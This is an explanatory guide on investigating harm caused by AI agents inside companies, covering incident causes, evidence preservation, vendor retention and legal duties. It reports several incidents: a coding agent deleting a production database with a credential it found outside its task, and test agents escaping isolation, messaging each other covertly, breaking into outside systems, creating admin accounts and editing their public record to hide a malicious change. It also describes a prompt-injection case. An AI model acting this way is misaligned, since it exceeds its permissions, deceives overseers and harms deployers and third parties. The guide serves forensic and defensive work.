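# Investigating an AI agent that has caused harm inside a company

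## How AI agents cause harm in companies and what an investigation must establish

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and acts on other systems through software tools. Companies use agents to write code, run servers, answer customers and make payments. An agent's mistake may therefore empty a database or send a payment to a stranger, rather than just put a wrong sentence on a screen as a chatbot's would. The deployer, the company using the agent in its own business, then has to find out what the agent did and why, usually with records that several other companies hold.

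### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS hosted the database with Railway, a cloud provider.

The founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had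 created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. One request deleted the live data and the backups in nine seconds. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and there was no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

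Railway replied on 28 April with a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab prints the same command as Crane and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The two accounts differ on the token and the backups. Crane wrote that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens, including one for a single project and environment, and puts the PocketOS token in the broadest class. He concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since the token types he lists restrict where a token works but not which operations it can perform there.

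Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway keeps further copies offsite. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane confirmed the recovery in a post dated 27 April, which Tom's Hardware reproduces. An investigator who had finished on Saturday night would have wrongly recorded a permanent loss of three months of data.

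The press accounts are less reliable than the statements from Crane and Railway. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud. None of these claims fits what Crane and Railway wrote. Their statements are first-hand, but both had a stake in how the incident was described, because Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had a product to defend.

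Crane also asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion, and the agent listed the rules it had broken. Headline writers presented this list as an apology. It is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

### The agent loop

Every agent of this kind runs on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's documentation describes much the same cycle for its own agent software.

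The cycle starts with instructions, which the agent software combines into one long text. This text contains a system prompt (standing instructions from a vendor), descriptions of the available tools, any rules the deployer has written for the project, and the user's request. A vendor here is a company that supplies the model, the agent software or a connected service. In Codex, each piece has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, with system messages ranked highest and the user's messages lower. The whole text must fit in the context window, which holds all the text the model can see at a given step and has a fixed maximum size.

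The model reads this text and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is one request to another system, such as a shell command, a database query or a payment. Many models first write a chain of thought, which is text for their own use, before they act or answer. The agent software, not the model, checks each request against the current permissions and runs it. The software then adds the result, such as a file, a confirmation or an error message, to the text and sends it all back to the model. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

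Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first round, the model requests a test run, which shows three failures. In the second, it asks to read two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it reports that it has fixed the bug. Each step depends on the result of the one before. According to Crane, the result that started the PocketOS incident was an ordinary credential error.

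When a run outgrows the model's context window, the software replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary, which vendors call compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a run may be lost this way, so a prohibition the user typed at the start may have been missing from the text the model was reading when it acted. Rules in a project file are more likely to remain in that text, because Anthropic's software sends the file again with every request. The transcript, which stores in order everything the model received and produced in a run, is therefore the central record, but an investigator has to know which part of it the model could see when it acted.

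Four parties have a hand in the loop:

| Party | In the PocketOS case | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Anthropic | Trains the model that produces each output |
| Agent-software vendor | Cursor | Assembles the text, offers tools, applies permissions, runs tool calls |
| Connected service | Railway | Receives the tool call, checks the credential, carries out the operation, returns a result |
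| Deployer | PocketOS | Sets the task, writes project rules, chooses permissions, stores credentials within or out of the agent's reach |

Probably none of the four companies involved (PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway) has a complete record of the incident. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor assembles the final prompt on its own servers, even for customers who use their own model API key. So PocketOS may never have held the exact text that Claude received. Anthropic may not have kept it either, because Cursor has a zero-data-retention agreement with Anthropic, according to Cursor's security page, *安全*. Railway received a command with a valid token, which identifies an account but doesn't show whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request.

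Safeguards have the same gaps. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

### The questions to answer

1. What happened? This means every action in order, with its effect on the outside system, and it includes whatever the agent did after the harm. The PocketOS backups show why the effect needs checking separately from the action: Crane published the correct command the day after the deletion, and he was still wrong about the damage.

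2. What had people told the agent to do, and what could it do? These often diverge. The agent's "confession" cites a ban on guessing and a ban on destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code). A deletion request to Railway is not a git command, so whether any written rule specifically forbade the act depends on the full text of the rules, which Crane did not publish. What the agent could do is clearer, since the token let it delete production volumes. A rule in a prompt is text that a model may fail to follow. A token without the power to delete would have stopped the deletion whatever the model wrote.

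3. What made the agent act as it did? This is the hardest of the five, and the one where a plausible story most easily passes for a finding.

4. Who could have prevented it, and at what point? The facts to collect are the chances each party had, such as an approval prompt, a narrower token or a delay before deletion. Who was legally responsible is a further matter.

5. Did it happen elsewhere, and could it recur? The same agent may have done similar things in runs that nobody looked at, and copies of the same token may sit in other files. Railway has since extended to API requests the 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had, so the same command today would leave time to undo it. An equally broad token for a service without such a delay would still be dangerous.

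### Three kinds of cause

The most useful structure available for answering the third question comes from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The paper draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's habits down to one person's slip.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it runs: training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the code around the model. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after somebody changed its system prompt.

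Contextual factors are how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received in a particular deployment. For example, a customer-support agent might look up each customer's orders before giving advice. If the order system limits the number of requests, some lookups fail and the agent gives generic advice instead.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted during a task. For example, a coding assistant that adds payments to a website may misunderstand what a subscription involves and leave out the code that bills customers each month. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws that show in outputs and behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

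One incident can have causes of all three kinds. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data. This is a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The software around the model did not filter the malicious text (system), an attacker could place an email in an inbox that Copilot read (contextual), and Copilot either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or did distinguish them and complied anyway (cognitive). Ezell and colleagues could not determine which of these two cognitive failures occurred, because the public advisories did not include the logs or the model's reasoning.

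Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, so people notice them first. In the PocketOS case, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. That explanation may be correct, but it gives nobody much to fix, and Ezell and colleagues argue that such errors arise because of the system and the context. The context here included a very powerful token in a readable file and a deletion command with no delay. Crane and Railway disclose almost nothing about the system factors, such as how Cursor's approval checks handled the command.

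### Why an agent is neither an employee nor an ordinary program

When an ordinary program deletes a database, an engineer can usually rerun it on the same input, see the same failure and find the faulty line of code. An agent's model has no such line to find, and the same input can lead to different actions because the software samples each fragment of the model's text from a range of possibilities. The differences build up, because a different command returns a different result, which then affects the agent's later steps. One rerun in which the agent behaves well therefore proves very little. Ezell and colleagues want the exact model version and sampling settings recorded so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

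An investigator can interview an employee, who will remember something of what he did even if he lies about it. The model has no such memory. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a developer sends the full conversation to the model with every request. (A newer option, still in testing, lets Anthropic store the conversation for a short time.) The same guide mentions that a developer can write earlier turns under the model's name, so those turns may not have come from the model. When Crane asked his question, the model therefore very likely received the record of the run with the question at the end, and composed an answer from that. If somebody had edited the record first, the answer would have been based on the edited version. In some products the record includes material the customer can't read. Codex, for example, passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it in encrypted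 form.

Abdelwahab, writing from a hosting provider's perspective, says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair the first error. This is one provider's impression, given without figures, and the company has an interest in the matter, but it is still a good reason to read the transcript well past the first harmful act.

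### How often this happens

Any estimate of how often AI agents cause harm in companies is uncertain. The public incident databases draw on news stories and voluntary submissions, as Ezell and colleagues point out, so they miss cases where a company restores its data and tells no one. The PocketOS case is in these databases because the founder wrote a furious post that drew more than 6.8 million views. Its entry on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page rests on three reports. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry written by AI software, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

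Reports of similar incidents since PocketOS show that the problem has continued. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server. These reports do not show how often such incidents happen, because calculating a rate would also require the number of agent runs that could have done damage but did none.

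An investigator should treat vendors' incident counts as leads. Firms that sell protection against agents benefit from defining "incident" broadly, while firms that sell agents benefit from defining it narrowly. Before using a count, the investigator should ask what counted as an incident, who reported it and whether the total includes near misses. The investigator should treat Crane's list of earlier Cursor failures, which he drew partly from press coverage and users' forum posts, the same way. Each item may lead to a real case with the same cause, but the length of the list doesn't measure how often Cursor fails.

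## Stopping the agent and preserving its records

On the first day, a company has to stop the agent and keep the evidence of what it did, and these aims conflict. Killing a process discards whatever it held in memory, and rebuilding a server wipes its disk. The usual order is to suspend the agent, revoke its credentials, copy its machine and memory, switch off automatic deletion and write to the vendors. If the agent is still doing damage, stopping it comes first, even if that destroys records. In most cases, though, the company can stop it in a way that loses very little evidence.

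### The first day's steps and what each can destroy

Pausing the virtual machine an agent runs on is usually the best way to suspend it, because a pause preserves what is in memory. Killing the process discards anything the agent software had not yet written to disk, and deleting a container (a disposable environment for running a program) normally deletes its files as well. Even a pause may leave an operation, such as a batch of payments, half finished on the system the agent was working on, so somebody who knows that system should check it before anyone resumes or cancels the job. The company also has to stop anything that could start the agent again, including scheduled tasks and other agents that the first one launched. Questioning the agent in the same session, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion, should wait until somebody has copied the session, because every new message adds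 to the record and may trigger compaction.

Next, the company should revoke every password, token and key that the agent could have read. These often include credentials that nobody meant it to use, as at PocketOS. Deleting a token can also delete the record of its permissions and last use, so it is safer to export those details first and then disable the token. Crane and Railway later disagreed about what permissions the PocketOS token carried. If nobody can find where the agent is running, revocation should come before everything else, because it can be done without locating the agent.

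A copy of the machine needs to include its memory as well as its disk, and to be made before anyone restarts, patches or rebuilds the machine. An ordinary disk snapshot leaves out the memory. A restart clears the memory, and on many Linux systems it also empties the temporary folder where some programs put their logs. Many virtualisation platforms can capture memory from outside the machine. This is preferable because a capture tool running on the machine overwrites a little of the memory it is copying. Responders often disconnect the machine from the network to stop the agent reaching anything else. That also stops the machine sending logs to the company's central store, so the last few minutes of logs may exist only on the local disk.

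Expiring log files, storage rules that remove old objects, chat retention settings and backups that overwrite earlier ones can all delete records automatically. Someone should copy the records before changing these settings, because in some software changing them triggers a deletion.

The company should send the letter to vendors the same day, because their deletion schedules are still running. A vendor trying to help may destroy records or make them unavailable by removing malicious content, closing an account or restoring a backup over the damaged storage, so the letter should ask vendors to make a copy before they repair anything. The company should also keep its own accounts open and avoid switching them to shorter retention.

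### AISI's response in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a hacking exercise with open internet access and the model vendors' misuse filters turned off. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team in charge began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines.

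Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and manual analysis, and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. A review of only the run that set off the alert would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, which is a good reason to preserve the records of runs that look normal.

The one-hour figure is impressive, but it is measured from the alert, and the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that general monitoring caught it only afterwards because nobody had set up live monitoring for the exercise.

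Some of the evidence was also outside AISI's machines. When somebody challenged the code change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The GitHub material was evidence but also a continuing hazard, so AISI worked with GitHub to remove it. An investigator should save such pages before they are removed and ask the host for their edit history, because the agent may have altered the visible version.

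### OpenAI's rebuild

OpenAI's incident that month took much longer to recognise. In internal tests of hacking ability, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another left each other notes on a package server, a store from which programs download software components. They used the same server, called Artifactory, to reach the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The shorter account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post of 26 August. The technical report that OpenAI (2026) published with it supplies most of this chronology:

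| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the server | One internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to an evaluation that was using the server as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
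| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found an administrator-level compromise, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | Tried and failed to reach outside addresses | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online and resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
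| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | OpenAI followed up an alert, stopped the evaluations and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

According to the blog post, the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. The technical report adds that OpenAI preserved the old server's storage before rebuilding, so much of the board probably survived as a copy. The more serious failure was that, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or its significance, although on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen such activity in May.

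Preserving a disk doesn't help much if nobody examines it before the system goes back into service. OpenAI had closed the route the agents used to become administrators, but the agents found another way to the internet within about a day of the restart. A sensible condition for restarting is that somebody can explain both what the agent was doing and which security hole it used.

OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who approves a restart. The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June if somebody had graded the alert as severe.

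The second response, on 19 and 20 July, shows the benefit of copying files before deleting them. The agents had been storing files in an account on an outside platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI preserved the publicly accessible files before removing them, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. The preserved files prompted the call between the companies, although the companies might have made the connection anyway because Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server.

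In the first hours of 20 July, responders contained the incident by disabling 311 repositories that had served as message boards and removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Revoking existing credentials would not have been enough, because a day earlier agents running a different model had made themselves new administrator credentials using key material that earlier agents had left in the server's cache. OpenAI reported that all workloads from the main model's family had been shut down by 23 July, then found one more version running on 29 July.

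Rebuilding servers poses the same problem for a company attacked by somebody else's agent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists rebuilding compromised servers among the company's first measures and mentions outside forensic specialists. Such specialists can learn far more if somebody copies the servers before the rebuild.

Later investigators depend on the records that first responders kept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent three people to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on about 1,300 transcripts and OpenAI's 20 July copy of the new message board. Agents had already held administrator access to the cluster running the board's server, so they could have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. METR found no case where they succeeded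 and thinks material changes are unlikely, but it cannot rule them out.

Most of the transcripts were also missing small pieces, partly because of container resets, and none gave the time of each action. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the times within the available time and computing budget. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Software can record the time of every action with almost no overhead, so a deployer should make sure it does before anything goes wrong.

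### What to preserve

Besides the transcript, an investigator needs records that show what information was available to the model, what it had permission to do and what each tool call did in the system that received it. In August 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies to check whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, external contacts, approvals and the artefacts left after the event. That list is a good start for a lawyer, but explaining the agent's choices also requires the exact model version and text it received.

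In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out where one agent, OpenClaw, keeps these records. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual Linux machine, performed one action at a time and copied the disk after each, then compared the copies to see which files each action had changed. They also read the source code to learn where to look.

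The table compares their findings with the records an investigation needs. Most of the files are in .openclaw, a hidden folder in the user's home directory.

| Record | Why it matters | Where it is in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text sent to the model at each step | Shows what the model could see when it acted | Missing; the transcript and memory files allow an approximation |
| Model version and settings | Anyone who reruns the agent needs the same ones | Configuration file and session index; the transcript marks changes of model |
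| System prompt and project rules | Show what people told the agent | Files such as AGENTS.md and SOUL.md; the assembled prompt may not survive |
| Tool definitions | The model chooses tools by their descriptions | Full descriptions missing; tool names may survive in the session index or logs |
| Tool calls and results | Show what the agent requested and what came back | Paired entries in the session transcript |
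| Retrieved documents and incoming files | May contain a prompt injection, and the originals may change | Media folder for users' files; tool results in the transcript |
| Memory files | Carry information from earlier sessions into later ones | Daily notes and MEMORY.md |
| Permissions | Show what the agent could do | Configuration file and its dated backups |
| Approvals | Show whether a person agreed to an action | The software can hold risky calls for approval; the study lists no separate file of decisions |
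| Logs of the systems acted upon | Show the effects independently of the agent's own software | Outside OpenClaw, with whoever runs those systems |

The first row is the biggest gap, because OpenClaw does not store the input it assembles for the model. An investigator can approximate that input, partly by recovering old versions of a memory file from the transcript wherever the agent read or edited it. But the transcript will not show changes that a person made to the file in a text editor. The deployer can get the exact input only by setting up logging software in advance to record the full requests, or by obtaining the model vendor's copy.

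Several of the other records disappear quickly. OpenClaw keeps its runtime logs in a temporary folder outside the main one and deletes log files more than 24 hours old. Gruber and Hilgert found that this clean-up runs when the logger starts and when somebody changes its configuration. A company that learns on Monday of an incident on Friday may therefore still have Friday's log, but could lose it by restarting the agent to inspect it or by changing the log settings to try to keep the log. These logs sometimes contain the only list of the tools available to the model in a given run. OpenClaw also keeps a register of the helper agents it launches, and may remove an entry as soon as the helper finishes or, by default, an hour after creating it.

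When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from the index, but the file stays on disk. A helper agent's transcript also often remains after the agent's register entry is gone. Investigators should keep the logs as well as the transcripts, because a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may mean that someone has tampered with the transcript.

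They should also copy the whole folder, even if they think they know which files they need. Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under fixed conditions and did not always get the same traces. For example, a request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled task and sometimes a line in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the agent checks periodically. Searching only the scheduled tasks would have missed some reminders.

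The study covers only one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and it leaves out memory and network traffic. Other agents may keep less on disk. Gruber and Hilgert cite earlier work by Walker and colleagues on AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together. In that work, the conversation existed only in memory, and investigators could recover fragments of it only some of the time. With an agent built like that, investigators who copied only the disk on the first day would lose the conversation.

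### Hashing and chain of custody

After copying the records, the company has to be able to show that nobody has changed the copy. The usual way to do this is with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. With a standard algorithm such as SHA-256, changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The person who makes the copy calculates its hash and writes it down. Anyone who later recalculates the hash and gets the same string knows that the copy has not changed.

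A hash cannot show that a record was accurate when somebody copied it. For the message board that METR studied, a hash from 20 July would reveal any later change to the copy, but would not reveal what agents with administrator access might have done to the board on the 19th. Copying records early is therefore worthwhile, as is collecting the same fact from systems that the agent could not reach.

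Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and whether it changed. For each item, investigators should record its source, who copied it, with what tool, when (including the time zone), its hash, and every later transfer. The original copy should go into storage that nobody can overwrite, under credentials that no agent has ever had access to, and analysts should work on duplicates. The hash of a live log changes with every new line, so the recorded hash has to come from the copy. Two exports of the same conversation may have different hashes just because their formatting differs, so the first export is worth keeping untouched.

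Copies of an agent's records are a security risk. OpenClaw's folder holds passwords and keys for messaging accounts and model providers, and transcripts often contain customers' data. The company should revoke those credentials before sharing the copies, and limit access to the people who need it.

### What vendors keep, and what to ask them for

Vendors may hold the text that the deployer lacks, but usually not for long. As of June 2026, OpenAI by default kept abuse-monitoring logs of the use of its API (the interface through which other software calls its models), which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law required it. OpenAI separately stores data that some features need to work. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, except when the customer controls the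 service's storage or has agreed to different terms, or when Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law.

A 30-day retention limit can easily be too short. In OpenAI's own incident, 68 days passed between the first note on the message board and the alert of 19 July. A customer who discovered a similar incident after the same delay, and whose vendor had a 30-day limit, would have lost the records from the first five weeks.

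Under a zero-retention contract, the model vendor may have almost no records from the start. Anthropic does not store inputs or outputs for such customers except to comply with the law or combat misuse. It does keep the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous content. These results are worth asking for because they could show that a classifier flagged something, even if the text itself is gone.

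Retention terms also change. Anthropic introduced a retention requirement on 9 June 2026 for zero-retention customers who used its Mythos-class models. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company was backing away from the requirement in September after business customers objected. An incident in July may therefore have left records that the same incident would not leave today. The investigator needs the contract and policy that applied on the day of the incident.

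Coding agents also keep records on users' machines. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* gives a 30-day limit for sessions that Claude Code stores locally. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a compliance service for organisations that keeps transcripts of local Claude Code sessions for six years by default, but doesn't capture sessions under zero retention. The records that survive may therefore depend on the company's settings, so an investigator should ask the administrator which were in force before assuming that the records are gone.

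A preservation letter should go to the model vendor, the agent-software vendor and every connected service. It should identify the accounts, API keys, request numbers and time window, with the time zone, and ask the recipient to keep:

- the full requests and responses, including the assembled prompt, tool definitions and any reasoning text, even where the vendor holds it only in encrypted form;
- the model version, settings and any change the vendor made to either during the period;
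- records of permissions, approvals, blocked actions and safety flags;
- access and operation logs, deleted items that are still recoverable, and backups;
- the model version itself, if the vendor plans to withdraw it.

The letter should also ask the vendor to state in writing what records exist, what it has already deleted and when the next deletion is due. The vendor may not hand over all the records, and model vendors in particular may refuse to release the model's full reasoning, but the purpose on the first day is to stop the deletion.

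In the United States, a letter asking a company outside the dispute to preserve records generally doesn't oblige it to do so, so the deployer may need a contractual right or a subpoena. A vendor that could become a defendant may have that duty, and the letter helps to show that it knew a claim was coming.

### When the legal duty to preserve begins

In the United States, the duty to preserve records begins when a company reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be long before anyone sues. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a leading 2003 decision, a federal court in New York held that a company must then suspend its routine deletion and issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter in a legal dispute. PocketOS had very probably reached that point by the day after the deletion, when its customers had lost their bookings and Crane had contacted lawyers.

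Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a company loses electronic records it should have preserved because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records cannot be restored or replaced from elsewhere. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The court may impose severe measures only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. It may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, instruct the jury to that effect, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

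Under Rule 37(e), a company that carelessly lets a log expire faces a milder response than one that wipes a server to hide its contents. If the vendor still has a copy of the log, the rule may not apply at all. The rule is harder to apply when the agent itself deletes the records. If the agent does so before anyone knows of a problem, it is hard to blame the company under this rule, because nobody yet expected a lawsuit. But if the company leaves the agent running for another week after learning of the problem, with access to its own logs, a court could well find that the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. It is not settled whether an agent's purposeful deletion could ever count as the company's intent.

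The duty covers existing records and does not require a company to create new ones, so a zero-retention contract that predates the dispute is not in itself a breach. It is harder to defend continuing to run the agent on those terms after a hold has begun, when the new runs also matter to the dispute. Deliberately destroying records may also be a crime. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison.

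English rules are more explicit about third parties. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial cases, Practice Direction 57AD requires anyone who knows that they are or may become a party to proceedings to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant documents. These include suspending deletion, notifying relevant employees and former employees in writing, and taking reasonable steps to make sure that third parties do not delete documents they hold for the party. In many cases, the duty therefore includes the letter to vendors. In other civil cases under Practice Direction 31B, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is contemplated. English law has no close counterpart to rule 37(e), but a judge may draw an adverse inference from missing documents, and may strike out a party's case if its conduct has made a fair trial impossible.

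### The EU AI Act's rules on logs and on altering a system

The EU AI Act's log-keeping rules cover only high-risk systems and are not yet in force. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name) to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places a matching duty on the deployer for the logs it controls. Other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, can change the six-month minimum.

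These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments adopted that year moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The duties will still not apply to many company agents. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, but a coding agent that deletes a database is not high-risk just because the damage is large.

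Article 73 concerns serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as a death or serious harm to property. It requires the provider to investigate, but the provider must inform the authorities before the investigation alters the system in any way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model or rewriting its system prompt to see whether the behaviour stops would be such an alteration. The provider does not need the authorities' permission, and the rule does not prevent it from switching the system off.

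Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement did not move its chapter. But it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk were postponed, so it probably has little practical effect until those rules apply. Companies still have reason to copy a system before altering it, because copying takes little effort and protects the investigation. Some also have logging duties from other sources. Banks and insurers, for example, have them under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025.

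### Keeping records that data-protection law would have the company delete

An agent's transcripts may contain customers' names, messages and payment details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires, and lets people ask for deletion in many circumstances. A litigation hold, however, requires a company to preserve relevant records. Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR resolves much of this conflict by exempting data from the right to deletion where a company needs it to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The UK version has the same exception.

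The exception covers only data that the company needs for the claim. After a single faulty payment, the company would struggle to justify a hold on every conversation its agents have ever had. It should define the hold by agent, period and affected system, move those records out of everyday use, restrict who can read them and write down the reason. It can keep deleting everything else on the normal schedule. For an incident like AISI's, where a review of all the runs found a second model, the first hold may reasonably be wide and then narrow as the review excludes runs.

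A US litigation hold does not by itself give a European company a legal basis under the GDPR for keeping personal data. The GDPR allows a company to process data to comply with a legal obligation, but only if the obligation arises under EU or member-state law. The company therefore has to rely on its legitimate interest in defending the claim and weigh that against the interests of the people in the records. It needs a separate legal basis to move the data to the United States.

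The conflict can also affect a vendor's other customers. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order came in copyright litigation brought against OpenAI by The New York Times and others. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to preserve new logs ended that September. An investigator who has missed a vendor's normal deletion date should still ask whether a court order or another hold has preserved the records.

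## Legal privilege and how to set up the investigation

Once the records are safe, engineers discuss theories in chat, someone drafts a timeline, and a consultant writes that the agent should never have had such a powerful token. If customers sue, their lawyers will ask for all of it. Whether the company must hand it over depends mostly on who commissioned the work, for what purpose, and who has read it, so the company should decide in the first few days who will commission the investigation, why, and who can read what it produces.

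### What US law protects

Attorney-client privilege is the right to keep certain communications with lawyers from opponents and authorities. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York (Rakoff, 2026) gives the usual definition, which covers communications between a client and a lawyer that the client intends to keep confidential, does keep confidential, and that are made to obtain or provide legal advice. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer how she configured the agent so that the lawyer can advise, her message will normally qualify, but the same message sent to her manager with the lawyer copied in probably won't.

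Work product is the US protection for material that somebody prepares because they expect litigation. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents prepared by or for a party or its representative, who may be a consultant rather than a lawyer. An opponent may still obtain the factual parts if they have a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Courts protect a lawyer's opinions and legal theories more strongly. A company that claims work product from a given date also admits that it expected litigation by then, so its duty to preserve records had begun by that date too.

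Neither protection covers facts. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), an opponent can't ask an employee what she told the company's lawyer, but can ask her what happened. Software produces an agent's transcript, its permission settings and the connected service's logs in the course of normal operation, and emailing them to a lawyer doesn't make them protected. At PocketOS, no lawyer could have kept secret the fact that the token could delete a volume, but a lawyer's memo on whether PocketOS had a claim against Railway could have been protected.

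It is harder to tell whether privilege covers a forensic report, because a company wants the report both to defend a lawsuit and to repair its systems. Many courts ask whether the company would have produced much the same report if a lawsuit had been unlikely. Others ask whether litigation was the primary reason for the report. The most useful precedents come from data breach cases, in which companies have fought over such reports for more than a decade.

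### The data-breach cases

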